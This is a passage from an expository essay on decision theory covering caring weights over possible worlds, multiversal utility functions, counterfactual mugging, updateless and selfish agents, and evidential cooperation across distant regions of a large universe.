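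Dai leans towards the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, so it tolerates arbitrariness best. He admits that it adds another hard problem about values. Greaves treats the weights of quantum branches in a similar way, but those weights come from physics, while an agent who weights all possible programs has to supply the numbers herself.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, defends a bolder version. He believes that no mathematical structure exists more than any other, but he cares more about the simple ones. He therefore makes the same choices as someone who believes that simple worlds are more likely. For example, he prepares for orderly observations over bizarre ones because his acts matter more to him in the worlds where he observes order. He sees no clear difference between preparing this way and expecting order.

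If orderly worlds are no more real than chaotic ones, why do we find ourselves in such an orderly one? Garrabrant answers that calling this unlikely assumes a measure over worlds, which he denies. His answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy people who wanted an explanation of the order.

Garrabrant's view also seems unfair to anyone who lives under complicated laws. If a universe takes 20 more bits to describe, he gives its inhabitants about a millionth of the weight. He replies that he is comparing two infinite classes of universes, not ranking one person above a million others, and that without a measure there is no fact about which class is larger. He adds that his weights are uniform in one sense, because all infinite strings of random bits count equally and simple universes come from more of those strings.

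Benya (2014) replied in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* that this takes the love of simplicity too far. Dai commented there that the original motivation for Solomonoff's method was not so much that the universal prior is the right one. This matters for Garrabrant's view. A slightly wrong prior does little harm in prediction, because evidence will correct it, but no observation will show an agent that she cares about the wrong worlds.

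Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, accepts caring weights but sees nothing special about simplicity. He is a mathematician by training and likes simple laws, but he could equally well rank universes by how dramatic they are. He also thinks that people who start with a prior that favors simple worlds are cheating a little, since they like simplicity partly from having already seen physics succeed.

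His alternative is a collection of distributions over worlds and moments, each with a weight and a limit on how much utility it can provide. If he gives 2% of his concern to one distribution, it cannot provide more than 2% of the total, even if space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought.

Matolcsi gives simple worlds only about 0.1% of his initial concern, yet he ends up acting much like an ordinary materialist. He reasons that someone in a simple-looking world can affect the most dramatic worlds only in roundabout ways, for instance if a deity there takes an interest in people from simple-looking worlds. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1% too, then cuts it to a quarter of that because they are contrived. The other worlds then account for 20% of his total influence, since they contribute about 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for the simple ones. He lowers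 that share to about 1% because he seems to live at an unusually important time for a simple world and has little idea what a deity would want.

He says the numbers are made up. The conclusion also depends heavily on using 0.1% twice. He argues that both figures reflect how odd it is to give special value to simple physics. But someone who thought a dramatic deity would probably raise people in simple-looking worlds would get a very different result.

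Choosing the weights directly lets Matolcsi avoid some strange implications of the universal prior. If moments that are easier to describe matter more, a civilisation could make itself more important by building the largest obelisk in the universe, since "the people with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't care about the obelisk. He also acknowledges that this freedom is dangerous, because he could keep adjusting the weights until each puzzle came out the way he wanted.

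### Is a false belief only a difference of taste?

A commenter on Dai's post objected that if weights express how much a person cares about each world, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. The commenter asked why anyone should then keep a prior that favours simple worlds, where horrible things can happen, instead of adopting a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything goes their way.

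Dai replied that thinking something still doesn't make it so. An agent's weights determine which choices are right, and she can get those choices wrong. Evidence also still matters. Matolcsi's example is the policy of getting a sword only if one has seen a lot of dragons, which is a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them.

Suppose Nina gives a weight of 0.9 to worlds with dragons and 0.1 to worlds without. Carrying a sword is worth 10 in a dragon world and −1 in any other. She has never seen a dragon, and only 1% of dragon worlds, by weight, would have looked like this so far. Her choice therefore affects dragon worlds with a total weight of 0.009, where taking the sword gains 0.09, and other worlds with a weight of 0.1, where it loses 0.1. She should leave the sword at home, even though she cares nine times as much about dragon worlds overall.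 If she took it because she had misjudged the 1%, she would be making an ordinary mistake.

Garrabrant draws a similar line between basic and derived beliefs. Suppose he knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone else thinks it is fair. On his view, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. He would therefore rather receive a dollar on heads than on tails, though this doesn't mean he wants the coin to land heads. The other person also has a basic preference for simple worlds, and made a factual error in concluding from it that this coin would behave like most coins, whereas the basic preference itself can't be wrong in this way.

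As for wishful thinking, Dai doubted that the commenter really had such weights. Dai asked whether the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, they probably already care more about simple worlds. Dai thinks wishful thinking comes from miscalculating what one's prior implies, because the brain rewards us for expecting good things. The commenter agreed that this was a good point but still felt there was a further question about what they would actually experience. When they had tried wishing hard for something, they had experienced failure.

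These replies explain why most ordinary errors still count as errors, but not all, because a creationist who reasoned perfectly from unusual basic weights would make no factual mistake. The other readings are only slightly better off. Two perfect reasoners with different priors can disagree about what any finite body of evidence supports, and the evidence won't show whose prior was right, though someone who thinks that only one world is real can still insist that one of the two is closer to the truth.

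### Finding gliders and paperclips

U can't rank execution histories until someone specifies which of them contain what the agent values. Dai calls translating our preferences faithfully into preferences about programs a major open problem. The problem resembles an ontological crisis, except that the agent must be ready for every possible physics at once.

Vanessa Kosoy works through a simple case in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. A glider is a small pattern that crawls across the Game of Life grid, and a glider maximiser wants as many gliders as possible, with later ones counting for less. Kosoy wants to free it from the assumption that it lives in the Game of Life, so that it would look for the game in any universe and maximise gliders there. The construction has five steps:

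1. Represent each universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.
2. Fix an encoding f that matches every sequence with one history of the grid, including histories that break the rules of the game.
3. Count the gliders among the cells that follow the rules, with a discount for lateness.
4. Subtract a penalty for cells that break the rules.
5. Average the result over all sequences, using the universal prior.

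A commenter objected that the agent's preferences depend mostly on the choice of encoding. If the game is running on a computer in a physical universe, f has to identify the gliders from the state of the hardware, and a stray cosmic ray could change that state in a way the game's rules don't allow. Someone could also design f so that gliders appear only in universes with some silly property, and the agent would then care only about those universes.

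Kosoy replied that f matches sequences and histories one to one, so it can't create or destroy information. Replacing f with another encoding changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that translates between the two encodings. Kosoy argued that this is no worse than changing the universal machine, and that it becomes negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The commenter answered that evidence can correct a probability but not a utility. That seems right. With K = 20, the factor is about a million, enough to reverse most choices.

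Under this construction, the later part of one universe is also the beginning of some other sequence, where the discount for lateness has had little effect. An agent that heavily discounts later events within each sequence will therefore still care a lot about the distant future.

Kosoy would also exclude some utility functions. Demski's agent wants to press a button at some point and can always put it off. Suppose a history is worth 1 if she ever presses the button and 0 if she never does. The histories in which she first presses it on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on are each worth 1, but they come ever closer to the history in which she never presses it, which is worth 0. Kosoy requires that utility never drop at a limit like this, and argues that the paradox then disappears. The requirement also rules out wanting a colony to arise some day without caring at all when. This seems acceptable,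 since a slight preference for the colony to arise sooner can satisfy the requirement.

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) proposes a method meant to avoid searching for objects inside unknown physics. The universal prior is a mathematical object that gives a probability to every finite string of bits, and it depends on all programs, including any that contain the agent. So we could give the agent a string describing the shape of a paperclip and ask it to make that string more probable. The agent would find our world within the universal prior, notice that it could act there, and make the world look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

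The same method can express non-separable preferences. Suppose A is a paperclip string and B is a staple string. An agent that minimises |P(A) − P(B)| wants to balance paperclips and staples across all programs, so whether it wants another paperclip here depends on how many staples there are elsewhere.

The post warns against using the idea because people might enter strings that describe happy brains, and the agent could pursue those and sacrifice everything else humans value. A commenter also pointed out that the quantum state of a memory chip holding a string looks nothing like the string. A short program might convert one into the other, but another commenter doubted this. They suspected that finding and interpreting the memory could take more data than specifying the universe and its contents together, which would bring back the original difficulty.

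A different response is to stop describing worlds as programs. A commenter on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* argues that an agent compares events on her own mental map. She acts the same way in every world where she has the same map, so she gains nothing by distinguishing those worlds in her reasoning. This fits Demski's proposal to start from events. However, it leaves open what makes an event on the map correspond to anything outside it, which matters for an agent with outside preferences because she wants the colony itself to thrive.

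### Structures that no program can compute

The universal prior assigns probability only to universes that a program can produce. No program can produce a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. An agent with this prior therefore gives zero probability to a universe that contains one, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

Dai and Kosoy argued about this in the comments on Kosoy's post. Suppose we find an alien artefact that seems to be a halting oracle. We can check its answers only where we have a proof, say from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Kosoy said the simplest hypothesis would be that the artefact reports whatever ZFC can prove. Dai asked what we should think if it always answered within a fixed time, never contradicted itself, and gave reasonable answers even on questions ZFC can't settle. Kosoy would conclude that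 it used a stronger theory. Dai replied that further tests could rule out one simple theory after another, which should make it increasingly likely that the artefact is a true oracle.

Kosoy also mentioned a theorem about a program that reads an endless stream of data and assigns a probability to the data matching one particular sequence. If that probability approaches 1 when the data match the sequence and 0 when they don't, the sequence must be computable. This is good evidence that a computable agent could never fully confirm that it had found an oracle, but weaker evidence that the agent should ignore universes that contain oracles, because people can care about things they will never be able to confirm.

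Dai worried that designers might build the assumption into a powerful AI, and that if the assumption were false, the AI could be unable to reason its way out of it. He suggested weighting programs for machines that have an oracle attached, which would include some uncomputable structures. But he didn't know how to make an agent care about all of them.

### Ranking what cannot happen

Even an agent who cares about a single ordinary program has to rank execution histories that can't occur. If S and the program are both deterministic, S will return exactly one output and the program has exactly one execution history. McAllister's list includes other histories only because nobody has yet worked out that they can't occur. To compare outputs, the agent still needs probabilities and utilities for these histories.

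Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles. Some are easy to think about. For example, if every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve, much of the internet's encryption would fail. That would still seem true if someone proved the supposition false. But in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the disproved supposition would also imply that the encryption survives.

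Soares and Fallenstein examine a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one of them. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it finds no proof that either action leads to the best outcome, in which it alone defects. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, so it cooperates.

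The method can go wrong when it evaluates another program. Suppose High leads to 3, Medium to 2 and Low to 1, and the program always returns Low. One can prove that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore also that if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3. An algorithm that considers Medium before High will recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein report that this problem doesn't arise when the algorithm evaluates itself. But the algorithm would need a halting oracle to check for proofs, and it helps little when an action makes a good outcome only probable. They knew of no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles, or of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts.

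Logical uncertainty affects outside preferences too. Suppose Ada's colony will thrive if a very late digit of pi is even and will die of plague if it is odd. She values the first outcome at 15 and the second at −5. Until she computes the digit, she gives each a probability of 50%, so her expected utility is 5. One of the outcomes is logically impossible, but she can easily say which she prefers because she only has to evaluate the colony, not a whole world with different arithmetic.

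Garrabrant keeps ordinary probabilities for cases like this and uses caring weights only for differences between worlds, though he leaves open extending the weights to inconsistent worlds later. Someone could care about such worlds. Suppose the hospital had given its one kidney to Bob because the digit was even, and would have given it to Ann had it been odd. If nobody could have known the digit in advance, many people would find this as fair as tossing a coin. But Ann could never have got the kidney, and Bradley and Stefánsson's lists need not contain any world in which she does, because they guarantee a world only for suppositions that aren't contradictory. A planner who still values what would have happened to Ann therefore has a preference about a logically impossible world.

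## Choosing for worlds the evidence has ruled out

A hospital planner may care what would have happened to Ann on tails, but once the coin has landed heads, none of the planner's choices has any bearing on it. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which a choice made after the toss does have a bearing on what would have happened on the other outcome. In Dai's version, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise.

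The coin lands heads. The predictor, which never lies, explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

| Policy | Final balance on heads | Final balance on tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateless agent pays because it ranks policies by the last column. The predictor doesn't have to be very good. The policy of paying costs ½ × 100 = 50 on average. If it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by d, it also gains ½ × 10,000 × d on average, which is more than 50 whenever d is above one percentage point.

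An agent that has updated on heads refuses to pay. It now gives tails a probability of zero, so it compares having $0 if it pays with having $100 if it refuses. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because paying causes a loss of $100 and is otherwise evidence only that the agent would have been rich if the coin had landed tails.

Nesov rules out the easy ways to escape the conflict. The predictor will never return, so a reputation for paying wouldn't benefit the agent. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that fines it $1,000 for refusing. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches, so the agent doesn't have many rich counterparts in other branches.

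A commenter on the post offered a more familiar case. A company has two lottery tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them must win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob really spent $100, and you may want more favours from him, so the case is weak evidence about what to do with a stranger who will never come back.

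### A rule or a preference?

Dai's AI pays the $100 partly because of its decision rule and partly because of its preferences. The rule is to keep counting the tails run of the program after seeing heads, but the AI's designer also had to include that run among the things the AI cares about. If the designer had left it out, the AI would follow the same rule and keep its $100.

A strong enough preference can also lead to paying without any special rule about evidence. Suppose Ada faces the same offer, updates in the ordinary way and is certain that the coin fell heads. She still gives the tails world a caring weight of w, and the heads world the remaining 1 − w. Paying is worth 10,100w to her and refusing is worth 100. She therefore pays if

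w > 100/10,100 ≈ 1%.

Ada has no false beliefs. She knows she will be $100 poorer, and she thinks the benefit in the tails world is worth it. But her concern for that world leads her to pay only if she counts what her choice indicates as well as what it causes. Her payment doesn't cause the prediction, so a causal decision theorist who cared about the tails world just as much would still refuse.

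With a smaller prize, Ada and a fully updateless agent can choose differently. If the predictor offers $101 instead of $10,000, paying averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 201 = $100.50, compared with $100 for refusing, so an updateless agent still pays. Ada pays only if w is above 100/201, or about 49.8%. If w is 40%, she accepts the original deal but refuses this one.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* dismisses the preference reading as a formal trick, arguing that nobody would care about an alternative reality without believing, at a gut level, that it is in some way real. The kidney lottery suggests otherwise, because people care that Ann could have won without believing that she actually won somewhere. Still, they care about her chance largely because it makes Bob's win fair, and it is stranger to want to give up $100 to enrich someone who never existed.

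It also seems coherent to stop caring about worlds once the evidence has ruled them out. Suppose Nina cares about a possible version of herself only while she thinks she might be that version. Before the toss she gives both results equal weight, and after she sees heads she cares only about what happens given heads.

The usual objection is that her plans change when they shouldn't. A person who means to go shopping but stays at home on learning that the shop is closed is still following her plan, which always included staying at home in that case. Nina planned to pay if the coin landed heads, but she abandons that plan when she learns that it did. Before the toss she would like someone to force her to pay, and after heads she would pay up to $100 to be released. This is a real drawback, though Nina can reply that her values are about herself and that she has learned which person she is.

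Her view can be defended against a symmetrical version of the problem, in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays ends up with $10,000 on either result, while someone who always refuses ends up with $100. But if Nina knows that she would decide the same way on both sides, her payment is a sign that she is about to receive $10,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so the evidential rule gives her an entirely selfish reason to pay. If the predictor asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, her two decisions could differ, and the argument is much weaker.

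### What could persuade someone to pay

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny asks what could move someone who isn't already updateless to follow updateless decision theory (UDT). The least controversial answer is a commitment made in advance. Someone who expects to face many problems she can't foresee can resolve now to act in each one as she would have wanted to commit to acting. This resolution is good by her present standards, and it covers a counterfactual mugging even if she has never heard of the problem.

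Whether Ada pays depends on the decision theory she used to make her resolution. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction on Monday, Ada makes her resolution on Tuesday, and the coin lands heads on Wednesday. If she used causal decision theory, she refuses, because Tuesday's resolution can't have caused Monday's prediction. If she used evidential decision theory, she can pay, because making the resolution was evidence of what the predictor had foreseen.

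Someone who has known the result all her life cannot appeal to commitment as a reason to pay. Suppose the predictor tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on tails. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have expected to gain by committing to pay. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* makes the same point about an AI that faces blackmail as soon as it is switched on. The paper argues that refusing the blackmailer then makes sense only given some metaphysical claim, such as that other realities exist and the AI's choice affects what happens in them.

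*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* also mentions academic forerunners. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", which means sticking to a plan even when doing so has become locally harmful. Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, agents should do what they would have committed themselves to doing. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes to call the whole subject "commitment theory" and no longer treat it as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. That would settle the dispute over the word "rational", but someone who had no chance to commit would still have to decide whether to pay.

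Stastny's second motivation, concern for the other world, can give people under the blue sky a reason to pay. He thinks it works for an agent who gives enough credence to the existence of a world where she was born under the green sky. If she cares about that world as much as her own, her credence only has to exceed 1%, because paying costs her $100 and brings a gain of $10,000 if that world exists.

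The third motivation, like Aaronson's reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, is that the agent might be a simulation. Suppose Ada cares about the real Ada and assigns probability s to being a copy that the predictor is running to see what the real Ada would do on heads. Paying has an expected gain of 10,000s and an expected loss of 100(1 − s), so she should pay if s is above 100/10,100. The threshold is the same as for w, but s is an ordinary probability, and causal decision theorists can accept the argument too.

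Stastny calls this approach "a pretty big mess". It assumes that the predictor tells the copy something false, although the problem described the predictor as honest. A coarse, low-compute simulation of a very capable agent might not choose as the original would. The predictor could also change what the copy wants. If the real agent wants paperclips and the copy wants staples, neither gains by helping the other, at least by causal standards. The agent also needs a theory of how likely she is to be the copy, and some combinations of such theories with causal or evidential decision theory lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

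This last difficulty is the main support for Stastny's fourth motivation for becoming updateless, which is that everything else has failed. Causal decision theory recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory recommends paying in some blackmail cases. Theories on which agents update also need an account of how an agent should reason from the fact that she exists and is having a certain experience. Stastny doubts such reasoning, but he thinks that giving it up leaves other questions open, such as which prior to use.

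### Updating as indifference

Updating normally means that an agent treats every world her evidence rules out as impossible. It could instead be a matter of preference, where she still counts those worlds as possible but doesn't care what happens in any world where no one is having her present experience. In counterfactual mugging, this means setting w to zero, so she refuses to pay. Both accounts lead to the same choice whenever her choice doesn't affect whether she has the experience.

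In the following case it does make a difference, and an agent who updates can go badly wrong. Suppose Nina wakes after a century of suspended animation. While she slept, a fair coin toss determined whether humanity flourished or died out. A predictor hands her a button that only gives her a painful shock. The predictor gives her the button only if humanity flourished and it predicted that she would press, or if humanity died out and it predicted that she wouldn't. Otherwise she would have woken without a button.

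Say a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, the shock costs 1, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If Nina updates on having the button and follows the evidential rule, pressing indicates a 99% chance that humanity flourished, while not pressing indicates a 1% chance:

| | After updating | Indifferent to worlds without this experience | By the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press | 989 | 494.5 | 499.5 |
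| Don't press | 10 | 5 | 500 |

She therefore presses. But the coin settled humanity's fate, so a policy of pressing doesn't improve the odds and only gives her a shock half the time. The updateless calculation in the last column gets this right. Indifference makes the same mistake as updating, because Nina has a 50% chance of getting the button under either policy, which halves both numbers.

This is a good objection to combining the evidential rule with updating, but not to updating in general. Under the causal rule, Nina doesn't press the button even if she updates, because pressing it can't affect whether humanity flourished.

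Indifference can also make an agent's choice depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding the same number to every outcome's utility ordinarily changes no choices, but here it can, because worlds without the experience always count as zero. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if it expects that agent to press a button. An indifferent agent presses if the resulting world has a utility of 10 and doesn't if it has a utility of −10. The ordinary idea of learning from evidence doesn't determine where zero should be.

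A person with these preferences wouldn't care at all about someone who had been exactly like her until five seconds ago and then didn't receive the button. Such preferences are possible, but few people are that selfish.

Dai has raised the possibility that an agent might care less about worlds where she doesn't exist without ignoring them completely. Her utility function might instead have two parts, an updateless concern for others and a concern for herself that changes as she makes observations. Suppose that a share s of the value Ada places on each dollar comes from the good it does other people. Both worlds keep their prior weight of one half, but once she sees heads, she stops counting the selfish value of money in the tails world. Paying costs ½ × 100 = 50 and gains ½ × 10,000 × s, so she pays if s is above 1%. She would therefore pay if the prize went to famine relief, but not if it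 could only buy her a holiday.

### Selfish agents

Splitting concern in this way is tempting because purely selfish preferences fit updateless theories badly. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

| Design | What it does on heads | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It values only its own perceptions, like AIXI | Refuses | It would want to become a different kind of agent |
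| From the start, its utility function contains a detailed description of the agent itself | Pays | Humans aren't born with such a description in their brains |
| It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one | Refuses | It would want to become a different kind of agent |

A commenter doubted that refusing the mugger was a mistake, and Dai replied with another example. A selfish person is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, she hopes that the copy that chooses will pick the two units. Once the copies exist, that copy takes the single unit for itself. She would therefore want to change her values before she is copied.

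Someone who notices her own values shifting like this could freeze them as they are now. If Ada does this after seeing heads, she refuses the present mugger but pays any later one, because people she counts as herself will see both results of a future toss. She could instead decide that the shift was a mistake and restore the values she had before the toss, in which case she pays now. But it isn't obvious how far back she should go. If she returns to her values from before her first observation, she cares about everyone equally and is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know which option was right, and also considered that people might simply value having a decision theory that isn't too alien.

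A commenter objected that nobody needs a detailed description of herself to be selfish. A pointer is enough, just as the same position on a hard disk picks out different data on different computers. That seems right about how a brain could represent selfish wants. But it doesn't settle whether Ada's pointer picks out the woman who would have seen tails, and her decision to pay depends on that.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai still counted the problem as unsolved. An updateless utility function ranks whole worlds, so it cannot express the wish "whatever happens, let it go well for *me*", which people do seem to have. Commenting on Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Dai conceded that updating may simply be correct for people with such values, but wondered why agents who have them should be so rare if the values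 themselves are correct.

### Which prior?

Even an unselfish agent has to decide which prior to judge policies by. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugger. Suppose an agent has a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting the mugger. On average, a policy of paying gains (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing gains p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

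A fully updateless agent can't use the fact that it has met the mugger to discard the worlds where it meets No-mega, because No-mega rewards it for what it would do in this situation. Its decision depends on how common it thought each predictor was before it met either, and no later observation will correct that estimate.

Abram Demski tests the policy of always choosing by the prior in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. An updateless agent pays the mugger. A week later the mugger returns, says it is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. The prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so paying has the same expected value as before. If the mugger returns every week for a year, the agent pays $5,200 over a coin toss that it has known all along came up heads.

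An agent that acts on its prior too early can also do serious damage. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other. Swerving is worth 0, driving on while the other swerves is worth 10, and a crash is worth −100. Committing to drive on has the higher expected value if the chance that the other will swerve is above 100/110, or about 91%. If each driver starts out 95% sure that the other will swerve, and both commits are made before either learns more, they crash. Either driver could have avoided the crash by waiting to see what the other did.

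One response is to let the agent revise its prior, but only for certain reasons. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, one of the people who first formulated the idea describes two acceptable reasons: becoming aware of a possibility one had never considered, and reflecting philosophically on how to set a prior. Learning that the coin fell heads is neither, so the agent still pays the mugger. This is more sensible than keeping one's earliest opinions forever, but someone has to decide which discoveries count as new possibilities and which as ordinary evidence.

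### When the coin is a digit of pi

Now suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, it asks for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. The agent has just learned that the digit is even. Before that, the agent had no idea which it was, and the policies of paying and refusing had the same averages as with the coin, $5,050 and $100.

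This time the other world is logically impossible. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed out that a multiverse doesn't help, because the digit is the same in every universe. No version of the agent anywhere collects the $10,000, yet an agent that hadn't computed the digit would have wanted to commit to paying.

Stastny accepts paying when the agent made a general commitment before she knew the digit. He finds no compelling justification for paying when she has known the fact from the start, and he considers it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds for their own sake. He does mention that she might still have a reason to pay if there are real worlds in which the predictor made the opposite bet, asking for money if the digit was odd, and her choice is linked to what happens there. But if the predictor chose its bet by some fixed procedure, there may be no such worlds.

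Calling concern for the impossible world "nonsensical" is probably too strong. Someone who thinks it fair to allocate a kidney by an unknown digit of pi already cares about what would have happened if the digit had been different. But paying requires this concern to amount to 1% of a person's total concern, and it is less clear that anyone cares that much.

The simulation argument is also weaker when the bet is on a digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor can show a copy of the agent a coin that has landed heads, and nothing inside the copy contradicts it, but a copy that hears a false claim about pi can check the digit. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one reader quotes a draft report by Martín Soto, who argues that the predictor would have to tamper with the copy's own arithmetic, and that there is no principled way to single out which part of a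 mind's computation works out the digit. Another commenter suggested that anyone who can't hold the whole calculation in mind at once might always be a version who has got it wrong. That would give a person some reason to pay, but it would give none to an agent that could see the entire proof at once.

Demski is the clearest supporter of paying. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he wants an agent to be updateless enough about logic to pay, but not so updateless that it loses track of how the problem works and acts randomly. That line is hard to draw. An agent that sets aside everything it knows about arithmetic can't work out that $5,050 is more than $100. Learning mathematics is also useful for nearly everything else an agent does, so it can't simply avoid learning digits that a mugger might later use. In 2023, Dai thought it was unclear how to make the most obvious version of the idea work.

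A commenter on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* defends paying as the result of a bargain involving three agents. The first knows the digit is even, the second doesn't know whether it is even or odd, and the third "knows" it is odd. The first has no reason to deal with the third, who can't exist. But the second doesn't know that the third can't exist, so she takes the third's interests seriously, and the first may have reason to deal with her. By doing so, he gives some weight to a person whose existence he can disprove. He still needs a reason to care what the second agent wants, and he may not have one if he thinks of her only as himself before he did the sum.

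## Cooperation between agents who value each other's distant regions

An updateless agent may give up money for the sake of a world that its evidence has ruled out. Some decision theorists recommend a similar sacrifice for the sake of agents who probably do exist, but who live too far away for anyone here to meet. Their proposal, *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), is to serve the values of similar distant agents because doing so is evidence that they serve yours. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gave the first detailed account of it in 2017. The argument goes roughly like this:

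1. The universe is large enough to contain a great many agents beyond our reach.
2. Some of them make decisions of this kind in much the same way as we do.
3. Our choice is therefore evidence about theirs, and a rational agent takes such evidence into account.
4. They want different things from us, and each side can sometimes do a lot for the other's values at little cost to its own.
5. We care about what happens in their regions, and they care about what happens in ours.
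6. So we should help their values when the cost is low enough, because they are then more likely to help ours.

Most cosmologists accept something like the first premise, because they expect the pattern of galaxies to continue beyond every horizon. The third premise assumes evidential decision theory or a similar theory, so causal decision theorists will reject it.

Douglas Hofstadter named the idea behind the second and third premises "superrationality" in 1983 and illustrated it with a game, which Oesterheld adapts. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" adds $2 to everyone else's payment, and anyone who replies "D" adds $5 to their own. If all of them reply D, each gets $5, and if all of them reply C, each gets $38. By the causal rule, D is better by $5 whatever the others do. By the evidential rule, C is better if replying C raises the chance that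 each other player does the same by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

The players in this game can be entirely selfish, because Hofstadter pays the money into their own bank accounts. Nobody makes such payments between distant galaxies, so an agent can gain from a distant agent's help only if she already cares about the place where that help does good. This is why the argument needs its fifth premise.

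### One forest or three libraries

Suppose Ada wants there to be forests, wherever they are. Omar, who lives in a galaxy she can never reach, wants there to be libraries, wherever they are. Ada can use her land for one forest or three libraries, and Omar can use his for one library or three forests. Neither of them cares about the other's good at all. This is how many forests there will be in total:

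| | Omar plants forests | Omar builds a library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada builds libraries | 3 | 0 |
| Ada plants a forest | 4 | 1 |

Omar faces the same table with libraries in place of forests, so the two of them are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Omar's chance of helping is q if Ada plants her own forest and q + r if she builds libraries. By the evidential rule, building libraries is worth 3(q + r) to her and planting the forest is worth 1 + 3q, so helping is better when r exceeds one third. For example, if Omar is 60% likely to help when she does and 20% likely when she doesn't, helping is worth 1.8 and not helping is worth 1.6. By the causal rule, his chance of helping is the same whatever she does, so helping always leaves her one forest worse off.

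Now suppose the land belongs to Nina, who wants forests only in her own region. Building libraries is worth 0 to her and planting a forest is worth 1. These values stay the same even if Omar is certain to do whatever she does, because his three forests would be outside her region.

If Ada values a distant forest half as much as a nearby one, helping is worthwhile only when r is above two thirds. If she values it a third as much or less, helping is never worthwhile, even when the correlation is perfect.

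Omar has to care about Ada's region too. If he wanted libraries only in his own galaxy, her three libraries would be worth nothing to him, and he would have no reason of this kind to plant forests. Oesterheld accordingly includes caring about the rest of the multiverse among the preconditions for cooperation. ("Multiverse" here covers any universe with enough agents in it, including a single infinite space.)

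### Many weak correlations

Ada has little reason to think that any particular stranger's choice depends on hers by close to a third. Oesterheld answers that there are many strangers. Suppose 99.99% of distant agents have never thought about the matter and do not correlate with her, while the remaining billion do. If each of that billion is 1 percentage point more likely to help if she helps, she should expect 10 million more helpers. It doesn't matter much that her help also reaches agents who give nothing back.

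Oesterheld's own calculation uses n agents whose choices match perfectly and whose goals are unrelated. Each can either produce an amount b of its own good or give an amount B to each of k randomly chosen others. If everyone gives, any one agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n gifts, so it expects n × (k/n) × B = kB in total. Giving is therefore better when

kB > b.

The number of agents cancels out. An agent who follows this rule gives her own values no priority over those of the other cooperators. In the forest example, k is 1, B is 3 and b is 1, so everyone should help.

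Agents can cooperate without helping the same agents who help them. Suppose Ada's choice is evidence about Omar's, Omar's is evidence about Cleo's, and Cleo's is evidence about Ada's, with no link in the other direction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to objections by defenders of the proposal, tentatively suggests that Ada should help Cleo. The policy is to help whoever's choice is evidence about your own, and if Omar follows it too, he helps Ada.

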